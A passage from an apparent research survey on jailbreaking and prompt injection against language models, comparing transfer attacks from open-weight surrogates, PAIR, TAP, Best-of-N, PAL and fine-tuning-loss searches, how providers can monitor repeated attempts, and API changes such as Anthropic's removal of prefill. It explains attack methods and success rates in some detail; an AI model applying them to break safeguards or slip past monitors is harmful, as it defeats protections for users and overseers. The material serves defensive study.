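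*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives a clearer comparison. It studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task for someone else. Suffixes optimised on Qwen3-4B succeeded 25% to 36% of the time on most of the larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates count only suffixes that had worked on Qwen3-4B, so a weak attack on the surrogate can't explain the difference. However, models from one family share much more than training data, including their design and tokens.

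*One Leak Away* (2025) studied models that different people had fine-tuned from the same starting model. A simple classifier could use the starting model's internal state to predict, with about 75% accuracy, whether a jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned version that was not in its training data. Fine-tuned models seem to inherit some of the starting model's weaknesses.

An attack can sometimes transfer between models that don't have a common origin. *SALSA* (2026) trained a model to generate suffixes, using examples optimised on Gemma-2, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1. The generated suffixes succeeded about 99% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, although none of those three models is known to be a copy of it. The paper concludes that optimised suffixes have a common structure across models, but GPT-3.5 Turbo is too easy to attack for this result to settle whether they do.

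Imitating a model's replies does not reproduce its resistance to attack either. Meade and colleagues trained a base version of Llama-2 on replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The student refused plain harmful requests almost as consistently as its teacher, but the search found working suffixes for it within a few steps. An attack on a distilled surrogate may therefore exploit a weakness the target lacks.

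### Overfitting to the surrogate

As a search keeps lowering its loss, its attacks may come to depend on details of one model. Zou and colleagues saw signs of this when success on closed models rose during the first half of their search and then declined, even though the loss on the surrogates was still falling slightly.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, sought to explain transfer by how models weigh the words of a prompt. They asked a model to name the intent of a request, removed one token at a time, and measured how much its prediction changed. In one attack optimised on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the suffix accounted for 63% of the total change on that model, drawing weight away from the harmful words. On Llama-2-13B-Chat the same suffix accounted for only 35%, and the model refused.

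Lin and colleagues then swapped the two halves of the suffix. The suffix's share on the original model fell from 63% to 40%, and the attack stopped working. They take this as evidence that the suffix depends on a precise arrangement of tokens fitted to one model. The comparison between the two models is stronger evidence for this, because the swap shows only that order matters, which is true of most text.

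If overfitting is the problem, readable prompts should transfer better, and in this study they usually did. Prompts that a language model had rewritten until they worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on 56.2% of requests to Llama-2-13B-Chat and 85.6% of requests to GPT-4, while the optimised suffixes succeeded on 1.4% and 27.2%. However, the judge checked only for stock refusal phrases, and the replies to the readable prompts scored low for harmfulness. The success rate of the study's own method, which replaces neutral words with synonyms, fell from 97.7% to 63.6% on GPT-4 when a second judge also had to find the reply harmful.

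An attack can be readable and still fail to transfer. Meade and colleagues also tested AutoDAN, which produces fluent text, and it did no better on the preference-trained models.

These explanations are compatible. A suffix that exploits details of its surrogate should still work on a model that shares those details, and two models might share them because, for example, their training data overlaps.

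### Using a prefill to choose the target

Most suffix searches aim for the same agreeing opening on every model. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) found in *AdvPrefix* that some models rarely begin that way, which makes the opening hard to produce, and that newer models often produce it but then give an incomplete or off-topic answer. About 90% of attacks on Gemma-2 failed, almost always for the second reason.

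One method uses prefilling to test candidate openings before the search begins. It prefills each opening several times and counts how often the result is harmful. It also measures how likely the model is to produce the opening on its own. The search then targets openings that score well on both measures.

An attack's success depends on how often the model produces the target opening and how often a harmful answer follows it. Suppose a search can make a model produce opening A 50% of the time, and a harmful answer follows A 10% of the time. The attack then succeeds 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of the time. If the search can make the model produce opening B only 20% of the time, but a harmful answer follows B 80% of the time, the attack succeeds 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of the time. A search that maximizes only the probability of the opening would choose A, even though B succeeds more often.

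In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, Zhu and colleagues report that better openings raised the success rate of Greedy Coordinate Gradient on Llama-3 from 14% to 80%. In the 2024 version, they report increases from 7% to 51% on Gemma-2 and from 47% to 59% on Llama-3.1. The judge rejected incomplete and off-topic answers.

Prefilling can therefore help an attacker even when the target does not accept prefills. The attacker can test openings on an open-weight surrogate and then transfer the resulting prompt. But the main experiments used the same model for choosing the openings, running the search and measuring success. The best opening varies between models, so one chosen on a surrogate could be overfitted to that surrogate.

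### Transfer to recent closed models

In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) evolved readable dialogues that lead up to a harmful request. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), researchers trained a language model by trial and error to write prompt injections against one OpenAI model, then tested the trained attacker on a related OpenAI model.

| Kind of attack | Found on | Tested on | Success rate |
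|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix (prompt injection) | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% |
| Optimised suffix (prompt injection) | Qwen3-4B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% to 7.7% |
| Readable dialogue | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5 | 70% |
| Readable dialogue | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% |
| Readable dialogue | GPT-OSS-120B | Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% |
| Readable dialogue | GPT-OSS-120B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% |
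| Readable prompt injection | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% (7.3% in ten tries) |

The readable dialogues did best, but Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues replayed only the 40 attacks that had produced the most harmful replies on GPT-OSS-120B. The 70% success rate therefore applies to attacks already known to work very well on the surrogate, not to the method as a whole. The gap between Claude and the other models is too large to be chance, and because the attacks were identical, the gap reflects a difference between the targets.

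In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026) optimised prompts while keeping them coherent, and argue mathematically that coherence guarantees transfer. They report strong transfer to closed models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, but their headline average success rate of 99.71% is for 26 open-weight models and is weak evidence of how well the attack works on closed ones.

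Even closely related models can respond differently to the same attack. The attacker in *Climbing the Hill* did poorly on GPT-5.6 Sol without further training. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), which plants harmful instructions in an agent's memory, tuned prompts on GPT-5-mini and then used them on GPT-5. The success rate fell from 80% to 70% with one type of memory and from 85% to 0% with another.

### Would better open models make better surrogates?

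If similarity drives transfer, attacks found on an open-weight model should work on closed models more often when the open-weight model represents text more like they do. Angell and colleagues found a stronger link between similarity and transfer in larger models, and their larger distilled students produced much more transferable jailbreaks than the original models had.

A better surrogate may also be harder to attack. Strong attacks transferred best in the same study, but the suffixes that Meade and colleagues optimised on well-defended models were often too weak to work on any model. An attacker therefore needs a surrogate that resembles the target but can still be jailbroken.

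None of these studies measured the effect of surrogate quality directly. The 70% rate on GPT-5 for attacks found on GPT-OSS-120B can't be compared directly with the rate of under 2% for attacks found on Qwen3-4B, because the two studies used different kinds of attack, tasks and ways of selecting prompts. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 also come from the same company, which may have helped the attacks transfer, but this can't explain the equally high rate on Gemini 3 Flash.

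A direct test would run one attack method on several generations of open-weight models, with the same search budget, and try the resulting attacks on the same closed model with the same judge. It would also need to measure success on each surrogate, to separate attacks that failed to transfer from attacks that never worked on the surrogate. The similarity measure can't replace this test because it requires a model's internal state, which closed APIs don't provide.

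## Which other attacks need only the text of replies?

An attacker who sees only text can still search for a jailbreak by having a second language model read each refusal and rewrite the request, or by sending random variations until one works. Attacks that rewrite the request averaged fewer than 50 queries on the GPT models of 2023 and 2024, but in a 2026 study they succeeded on only 5% to 9% of requests to recent Claude models. Random variation needs hundreds or thousands of queries. Two other methods that look similar depend on numbers from the API.

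### Rewriting the request after a refusal

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which one language model attacks another. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge classifies the reply as a jailbreak or not. If it isn't one, the attacker receives the reply and the verdict, identifies what to improve and writes a new prompt. Each prompt starts a new conversation with the target, while the attacker's own conversation includes all its earlier attempts.

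The researchers ran 30 of these exchanges in parallel for up to three rounds, so PAIR sent at most 90 queries per harmful request. It succeeded on 48% of 100 requests to GPT-4, with an average of 23.7 queries per success, and on 73% of those to Gemini Pro. But it succeeded on only 3% of requests to Claude Instant 1.2 and never on Claude 2.1. Greedy Coordinate Gradient needs thousands of times as many queries as PAIR.

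*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends PAIR into a tree search called TAP. In each round, the attacker writes four versions of every surviving prompt. An evaluator model discards versions that have drifted from the original request, the target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10. The ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round. The score guides the search in place of a logprob, although it is another model's rating of the text rather than a measurement of the target.

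TAP succeeded on 90% of 50 requests to GPT-4, with an average of 28.8 queries. In the same test, PAIR succeeded on 60%, with an average of 39.6. On Claude 3 Opus, where the transferred suffix in the 2024 study had never worked, TAP succeeded on 60% with an average of 116.2 queries.

Much of these attacks' success probably comes from trying different approaches, so learning from refusals may matter less than their design suggests. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP's success rate fell from 84% to 48% when the attacker wrote one version at a time, even though the researchers repeated this search until it had used more queries than the full one. Chao and colleagues also recommend many short exchanges over a few long ones. Discarding off-topic prompts mainly saved queries, cutting TAP's average from 55.4 to 22.5.

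A classifier that screens replies does not necessarily stop these attacks. When Mehrotra and colleagues added one, TAP still succeeded on most requests to most of the models.

### Repeating a request with random changes

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses the replies only to recognise success. It makes random changes to the characters of a request, such as their capitalisation, and sends new versions until a judge finds a harmful reply. With up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 requests, it succeeded on 89% of them for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 100 versions, it succeeded on 50% for GPT-4o, at a cost of $9, and 41% for Claude. The researchers checked the apparent successes by hand, but also counted incomplete answers if they contained relevant information.

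After 500 tries on GPT-4o, the random changes gave a success rate of 56%, about 22 times the rate from resending the original request unchanged. But successful prompts gave harmful text only about 30% of the time when the researchers sent them again.

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate after N tries roughly followed a power law:

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a curve through the two results gives b as about 0.28 and implies a success rate of about 63% after 1,000 tries and 88% after 100,000, so each tenfold increase in tries brings a smaller gain. Across text, images and audio, forecasts based on the first 1,000 tries missed the final success rate by an average of 4.6 percentage points.

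As with restarts, the curve rises slowly because some requests are much harder than others. If request i has a chance pᵢ of success on each try, the expected success rate is an average over the requests:

success rate after N tries = average of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N]

Suppose half the requests have a 10% chance of succeeding on each try and the other half have a 0.01% chance. About 50% of requests will have succeeded at least once after 100 tries each, 55% after 1,000, and 82% after 10,000. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a Beta distribution to model how these chances vary across requests. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) uses a log-normal distribution and argues that the results do not follow a clean power law. The choice of distribution matters most for forecasts far beyond the tested number of tries, which depend on requests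 that have not yet succeeded.

Repeated tries can also get past a separate defence. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a defence on a small open-weight model. The defence stopped 99.8% of single tries, but when each of 100 requests was tried 100 times, at least one try succeeded for 12 of the requests.

### Searching with the help of a surrogate

*PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) combines a transfer attack with direct queries to the target. It uses gradients from an open-weight surrogate, Vicuna-7B, to propose changes to a suffix, and also uses the surrogate to filter out weak candidates. It then scores the remaining candidates by querying the target. Optionally, it trains the surrogate further on the target's replies so that the surrogate predicts them better.

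PAL needs more than the text of replies, although it is sometimes described as needing only queries. It computes its scores from the target's logprobs and uses logit bias to reveal the logprobs of tokens the API would not normally list. Sitawarin and colleagues say they cannot attack an API that offers neither logprobs nor logit bias. In March 2024, OpenAI restricted the combination of settings that PAL relied on.

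With a budget of 25,000 queries per request, PAL succeeded on 84% of 50 requests to one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 74% to a newer one. Training the surrogate on the target's replies contributed little. Without it, the rates were 78% and 70%, or three and two fewer successes. On Llama-2-7B, this training lowered the success rate from 48% to 42%.

A surrogate trained only on the text of a target model's replies can still support an ordinary transfer attack. In *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring*, Mu, He and colleagues (2024) trained a surrogate on GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies to harmless requests and reported success rates of up to 92% against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

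### Training loss as a substitute for logprobs

A provider can hide logprobs in its chat API and still reveal similar numbers elsewhere. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own examples and report the training loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts each example's reply. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used this loss to guide a search on Google's Gemini models. They set the learning rate, which controls how much training changes the model, so low that the model barely changed. The reported loss then indicated how likely the original model was to give a chosen reply. It tracked the logprobs almost perfectly for long replies and less closely for short ones.

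The researchers tested prompt injection, not jailbreaks. They surrounded 40 existing hidden instructions with strings found by the search and compared the results with a control that used random numbers in place of the loss:

| Model | Original instruction | Search with random numbers | Search with training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |

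The loss therefore added about 21 percentage points on each model. The control also improved on the original instructions, presumably because each search could keep the best of many attempts.

Labunets and colleagues told Google about the problem in November 2024. In April 2025, Google restricted the learning rate to rule out very small changes and required the service to process at least four examples at a time. According to Google, this stops attackers from matching losses to individual inputs. The researchers warn that such limits also take control away from legitimate developers, who need detailed settings and losses to train their models well.

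### How the attacks compare

| Attack | What the API must return | Target | Queries per request | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Text | GPT-4 | Up to 90 | 48% |
| TAP | Text | GPT-4 | 28.8 on average | 90% |
| TAP | Text | Claude 3 Opus | 116.2 on average | 60% |
| Best-of-N | Text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Up to 100 | 41% |
| Best-of-N | Text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Up to 10,000 | 78% |
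| PAL | Text and logprobs, with logit bias | GPT-3.5 Turbo (newer version) | Up to 25,000 | 74% |
| Fine-tuning loss (prompt injection) | Text and training loss | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 90 fine-tuning calls | 65% |

The query counts measure different things. Each fine-tuning call scored 1,000 candidate prompts, so the 90 calls scored 90,000. The counts for PAIR and TAP exclude calls to the attacker and evaluator models. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore prefer to compare costs. On the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimated that PAL cost $0.88 per successful jailbreak and TAP $1.68, even though PAL sent far more queries to the target.

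The judges differ too. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the average success rate of the same eight attacks ranged from 20.0% to 68.3% when only the judging procedure changed, and so did which attack did best. TAP's advantage over PAIR is fairly reliable because Mehrotra and colleagues tested both the same way, but readers can't use the table to rank the other methods.

### Results on recent models

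*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports the largest recent test. It covered three Claude models with text-only access and used up to 7,826 harmful requests per attack. A jailbreak counted only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified the reply as harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
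|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR | 7.7% | 4.7% (incomplete run) | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, without feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

On Fable 5, TAP succeeded about 12 times as often as a single persuasive rewording, but on Fable 5.1 it succeeded only slightly more often than the rewording. How much searching helps therefore depends heavily on the target. The attacks on Fable 5.1 also used a newer attacker model, so their higher success rates don't necessarily mean that Fable 5.1 is less robust than Fable 5.

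The fall from 60% to below 9% probably overstates how much Claude has improved, because Franco's test used strict judging and a small search. The panel confirmed only 15.5% of the PAIR jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 that the attack's own scorer had flagged. If Franco had counted them all, PAIR's success rate would have been about 49%. TAP ran for three rounds and kept four prompts after each, which allows about 24 queries per request, compared with an average of 116 on Claude 3 Opus in the original study.

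Attack success rates vary widely across other companies' models. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), TAP, with only ten queries per request, succeeded on 62% of requests for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 15% for a Claude 5.5 model. PAIR succeeded on 22% and 2%, respectively.

*aiXamine* (2026) scores robustness to PAIR from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. Claude 4.5 scored 96, GPT-5 75 and Gemini 3 20. Gemini 3 scored about 95, however, on a separate set of jailbreaks that did not adapt to its replies. Two open-weight Qwen3.5 models scored 98 and 99, so a model can resist PAIR well even when anyone can read its weights and probabilities.

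A stronger attacker model might do better than the smaller open-weight models Franco used, which had 27 to 32 billion parameters. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated) cites a 2026 experiment in which reasoning models held whole conversations with their targets and had an overall success rate of 97.14%.

### Can a provider notice the repeated attempts?

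Repeated queries also give the provider more chances to detect an attack. Suppose a monitor detects each attacking query with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. Over 29 queries, about TAP's average on GPT-4, the probability that it detects at least one is 95%. But false alarms accumulate too. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary requests, 63% of customers who send 1,000 requests will trigger at least one alarm. A provider can't sensibly close an account after a single flag, so it has to combine evidence from several requests.

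*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious past prompts and checks them together with each new prompt. This improved detection even when the user had also sent many harmless prompts, but it depends on the provider being able to trace all the prompts to one person.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) gives better evidence about attackers who use several identities. Six testers made more than 100,000 attacks on successive versions of a monitor, using 1,159 user IDs. The monitor became more likely to flag harmful requests as related activity built up across sessions, because attackers reused variants of the same jailbreak even after changing IDs. Detection did not improve as activity built up within one conversation.

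Looking for similar queries can wrongly flag ordinary users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), a paper on classifiers, points out that a harmless series of stills from a security camera can look like an attack. Many legitimate programs likewise send a language model thousands of nearly identical requests.

Surrogate training is harder to notice because the queries can be harmless and come from many accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studied attempts to copy a model in this way. For the least detectable type of campaign, weekly detection rates were at most 1%. Combining evidence over several weeks helped, but campaigns that imitated normal traffic took longer to detect.

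Rate limits would hinder some attacks much more than others. A limit of 100 tries per request would have cut Best-of-N's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 78% to 41%, but would hardly have affected PAIR or TAP on GPT-4. Labunets and colleagues hit no rate limit on their fine-tuning calls. Franco was able to send hundreds of thousands of attempts through a single hosted gateway, though a provider might treat a known research account more leniently than an anonymous one.

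## How have providers changed their APIs?

Providers have restricted what callers can write into a request as well as which probabilities they can read. OpenAI declined to offer prefill because, according to a post on its developer forum, prefill gets around some of its safety training. Anthropic encouraged developers to use prefill until February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6 without it. Its newest models also limit changes to the conversation around their reasoning, but Anthropic says this is to stop people from copying its models. Prefill still works on some other companies' models, a few older Claude models, and open-weight models that people run themselves.

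### OpenAI's decision not to offer prefill

In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a forum thread about text that the company adds to developers' system messages, someone writing for OpenAI confirmed that it adds a sentence giving GPT-4o mini's knowledge cutoff. The writer said that OpenAI normally wants developers to control everything the model sees, but that it had no plans to allow prefill. The writer wished it could, and thought prefill very useful for prompt engineering, but explained that "it's so effective, it gets around some of our policy/safety training".

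Do, the Trend Micro developer, identifies the writer as an OpenAI engineer. The statement is undated, but another user, vb (2024), posted in the thread on 8 September 2024. A forum reply is weaker evidence than a published policy, but the writer is unusually frank about why a provider would leave out a feature that its customers want. In *AMA on the 17th of December with OpenAI's API Team*, a developer asked whether OpenAI would support prefill, as Claude already did, or had a reason not to.

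### Anthropic's withdrawal of prefill

Anthropic extended prefill on 15 January 2025 by letting callers combine it with tools, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). A tool is an outside function, such as a weather lookup, that the caller's software can run when the model requests it. On 5 February 2026, the company launched Opus 4.6 and announced that the model did not support prefill.

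In the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, a report on its tests of the model, Anthropic described partial-turn prefill as "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". It did not say that misuse was the reason for the change, though that is the natural reading. Callers could still forge complete earlier replies.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which followed on 17 February, did not accept prefills. Anthropic said in the model's *System Card* (2026) that partial-turn prefill was not available for Claude 4.6 models. Its *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* also lists Sonnet 4.6 among the models that reject prefill, and Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 among those that accept it. Accounts differ on whether Sonnet 4.6 accepted prefills, possibly because the release notes for 17 February don't mention the subject.

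The Sonnet 4.6 card also describes partial-turn prefill as more powerful than forging earlier replies. Anthropic's automated audit tested only forged replies, so it doesn't show how Sonnet 4.6 would respond if a partial-turn prefill did reach it.

The main changes to the Claude API, mostly from the release notes, were:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | Callers can combine prefill with tools |
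| 14 November 2025 | Structured outputs, which make a reply fit a schema, enter beta |
| 29 January 2026 | Structured outputs leave beta |
| 5 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 launches without prefill |
| 17 February 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 launches without prefill |
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 launches without prefill and without a way to turn reasoning off |
| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 drops forced tool use and checks earlier context for new accounts |
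| 22 September 2026 | Opus 5.5 launches with the same limits as Fable 5.1 |
| 7 October 2026 | Haiku 5.5 launches, and prefills that worked on Haiku 4.5 can return an error |
| 9 November 2026 | Fable 5.2 checks earlier context for all accounts |

### The error and the replacements

The API now rejects a request that ends with a prefill before it reaches the model, and returns error 400, the standard web code for an invalid request. The error message begins "This model does not support assistant message prefill" and includes an instruction to end with a user message.

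In the migration guide, Anthropic suggests a different replacement for each use of prefill:

| What the prefill was for | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|
| Fixing the format of the reply | Structured outputs, or a tool with a fixed list of options |
| Skipping an introduction | A system prompt that asks for a direct answer |
| Avoiding an unwanted refusal | Clear instructions in the user's message |
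| Continuing an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes where the reply stopped and asks for the rest |
| Reminding the model of context | The same reminder in the user's turn |

Structured outputs are arguably better than prefill for fixing a format, because they guarantee that the whole reply fits the schema, while a prefilled opening bracket only makes that likely. The other replacements are weaker but also safer, because they rely on instructions to do what a prefill would have started, and the model may not follow them.

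The entry on refusals shows that some developers had a legitimate reason to use prefill. If Claude wrongly refused a harmless request, the developer could write the first words of an answer and let it continue. Anthropic now says that clear instructions are usually enough. The migration guide gives no figures to support this, but it is plausible for recent models, since Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 wrongly refused requests less often than its other recent models.

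### What the change cost developers

Developers had little notice. The removal first appears in the release notes on the day Opus 4.6 launched. Structured outputs had left beta on the Claude API only a week earlier and were still in beta on Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry, two cloud services that also sell access to Claude. But older models still accepted prefills, so existing programs kept working until their developers switched models.

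Much of the trouble came from software whose developers may never have meant to prefill. jcbjoe reported that Pipecat, a framework for building voice assistants, crashed whenever a Claude 4.6 model made a tool call, because the next API request ended with an assistant message. In *Discourse AI*, a user of a forum chatbot got the same error after switching from Claude 4.5, which had worked well.

Similar complaints appeared on Google's developer forum. In *[Bug] HTTP 400 Error when creating files using the Claude model*, a user could chat with Claude but got the error whenever they asked it to create a file, which worked with Gemini. In *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, one user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, estimated in June 2026 that more than 70% of requests failed, and couldn't tell whether Anthropic or Google had changed something. Opus 4.6 had rejected prefills since its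 launch in February, so Antigravity more likely changed how it built its requests.

The usual fix was to add another message. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) announced that from 2 April Agno's agent framework would detect models that don't support prefill and add a user message after the final assistant message. The developers of LiveKit, a voice framework, had chosen a blank message for the same purpose, according to jcbjoe.

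This stops the error but does not restore prefilling. The assistant message becomes a finished turn, the user appears to have replied, and the model starts a new turn. Developers would still need to rewrite any program that relied on Claude completing a half-written sentence or an open bracket. Some developers have instead converted each prefill into an instruction to start the reply with the same words, but the model can still start differently.

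These reports contradict Do, who recommends that every API reject requests ending with an assistant message and says that this has no impact on normal use. The reports don't show how many developers such rejections affected, though, and most of the failures they describe probably took only a small code change to fix.

### Always-on reasoning and the end of forced tool use

Some newer Claude models also limit callers' ability to turn off the model's reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking. Fable 5, released in June 2026, did not let callers turn it off at all. Opus 5, released in July, let them do so only at the "high" effort level or below. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that Opus 5.5 returns an error to any request that tries to disable thinking. Callers can still reduce thinking by lowering the effort setting.

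Sonnet 5.5 is an exception. It rejects the old setting for disabling thinking, but it has a new one that stops the model from thinking before it answers. The new setting also works only at high effort or below.

Always-on thinking could make some attacks harder. GPT-OSS-120B resisted most prefills far better when it reasoned than when the attacker skipped its reasoning. Callers of Opus 5.5 can't disable the reasoning or write the start of the answer. But the model adjusts how much it reasons to the task, which Anthropic calls "adaptive" thinking, so a careful check of every request isn't guaranteed. Nobody seems to have measured how much always-on thinking protects Claude.

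Opus 5.5 also rejects forced tool use. Fable 5.1 began doing so three weeks before Opus 5.5, and Sonnet 5.5 six days after it. Earlier models let the caller require a call to a particular tool, or to any tool on a list, which gave the caller some control over the form of the reply, a little like a prefill. Now the model can answer in text instead, so Anthropic advises developers to explain in the prompt when it should use each tool. Developers can still mark up to 20 tools per request as "strict", which guarantees that any call to them has the right structure.

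Anthropic doesn't give a reason for either change in its guides to these models, so neither change is evidence of a policy against jailbreaks. Both might result from how the company now trains or runs its models.

### Preserved thinking

In the help article *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic says that the restriction of that name is meant to protect its models against unauthorised distillation, and the restriction is not a jailbreak defence.

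The restriction concerns thinking blocks, which are encrypted records of Claude's reasoning that Claude can read but callers can't. Callers send these blocks back with the rest of the conversation so that Claude can build on its earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic, someone could edit the conversation before a block and get Claude to decrypt and print the block's contents. Distillers did this on an industrial scale, often through thousands of fake accounts.

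Anthropic's API now checks that everything before a thinking block is the same as when Claude produced the block. According to Anthropic's technical page, also called *Preserved thinking*, the check covers the system prompt, the tools and every earlier message. Suppose a conversation has thinking blocks in its second and fifth turns. If the caller's software shortens the third turn to save space, the block in the fifth turn fails the check, but the one in the second turn remains valid. If the software changes the system prompt, both blocks fail.

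A failed check normally produces an error. The caller can have the API remove the affected blocks instead, and Claude then answers without that reasoning. Anthropic recommends this only as a temporary fix, because it can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude generates.

The check began with accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. For those accounts, it applies to Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. It applies to every account on Fable 5.2 and on Mythos 5.2, the version for organisations that Anthropic has verified. It also covers customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

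Two rules limit where a thinking block will work. First, each model can read blocks from only certain other models. Opus 5.5, for example, can't read blocks from any Fable model. Anthropic says such limits hinder attempts to move reasoning from more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards. Second, on Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, a block works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. This makes stolen or shared transcripts less revealing and stops banned distillers from continuing with a new account. If a block breaks either rule, the API drops it without returning an error.

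These rules also cause problems for ordinary developers. Long-running agents often summarise old messages, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through a task, and each of these can invalidate later blocks. Anthropic has added ways to do all three without editing earlier turns, though several are still in beta. It also notes that keeping the start of a conversation unchanged lets the API reuse earlier work more often, which makes replies faster and cheaper.

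Preserved thinking does little to stop the attacks in this report, because the check applies only to thinking blocks and a caller can still start a conversation with invented replies that contain no thinking blocks. Its link to misuse is indirect. Anthropic argues that a model trained on Claude's reasoning could gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development.

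Google has a comparable but looser system. According to its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, Gemini 3 returns encrypted "thought signatures", which callers must send back unchanged. If a signature is missing from the current turn while the model is using tools, the API returns an error. Google doesn't strictly enforce the rule in ordinary chat, but warns that the model will reason less well if signatures are left out. The guide describes the signatures as a way to maintain the model's reasoning between requests and doesn't mention distillation.

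### Trend Micro's test

In April 2026, Trend Micro published a test of prefilling on models from several providers. The test also showed which of them accepted prefilling requests. Trend Micro sells the scanner that Do used and recommends it in the article, so the company had a commercial interest in finding vulnerabilities.

Do tried 14 versions of the attack. Some began the model's reply with plain agreement or a fixed format, such as a numbered list. Others disguised the request as a copying task, or first set up a persona and invented an earlier reply in which the model agreed to play it. Each attack aimed either to get malicious code or to make the model reveal its system prompt. Do made 420 attempts on each model.

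| Model | Reached through | Successes out of 420 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google Cloud | 66 | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Google Cloud | 35 | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Trend Micro's own servers | 14 | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Trend Micro's own servers | 13 | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | Microsoft Azure | 6 | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Trend Micro's own servers | 3 | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | Microsoft Azure | 2 | 0.5% |
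| Claude Opus 4.6 | Google Cloud | 0 (rejected) | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Amazon Bedrock | 0 (rejected) | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Amazon Bedrock | 0 (rejected) | 0% |

The article refers to 11 models but gives results for ten. It also says that each of the 14 versions used 30 prompts for each aim. That would make 840 attempts, so Do presumably used 30 prompts in total or split the versions between the aims.

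The three zeros occurred because the APIs rejected the requests, so they don't show whether the models would have refused. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B complied with most requests when other researchers prefilled their responses. Blocking the final assistant message therefore stopped prefilling completely on Bedrock but left the models themselves as vulnerable as before.

The other rates are much lower than those in most studies of prefilling, partly because they count attempts instead of requests. If Do used the same 30 prompts for every version, the 66 successes on Gemini 2.5 Flash could have come from as few as five prompts (17%) or from all 30. The article doesn't report the share of prompts that worked in at least one version, which would matter to an attacker who could try them all. Revealing a system prompt is also a different kind of failure from giving instructions for a weapon.

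It is hard to say how much of the success came from prefilling, because the article gives no results for the same prompts without a prefill, and most of the successes came from the persona versions, which combined a prefill with a forged earlier reply. The article also doesn't give the scanner's criteria for success. Some of the code was fairly innocuous. Do's example from Gemini is a short script that opens an alert box, a standard way to demonstrate a web vulnerability.

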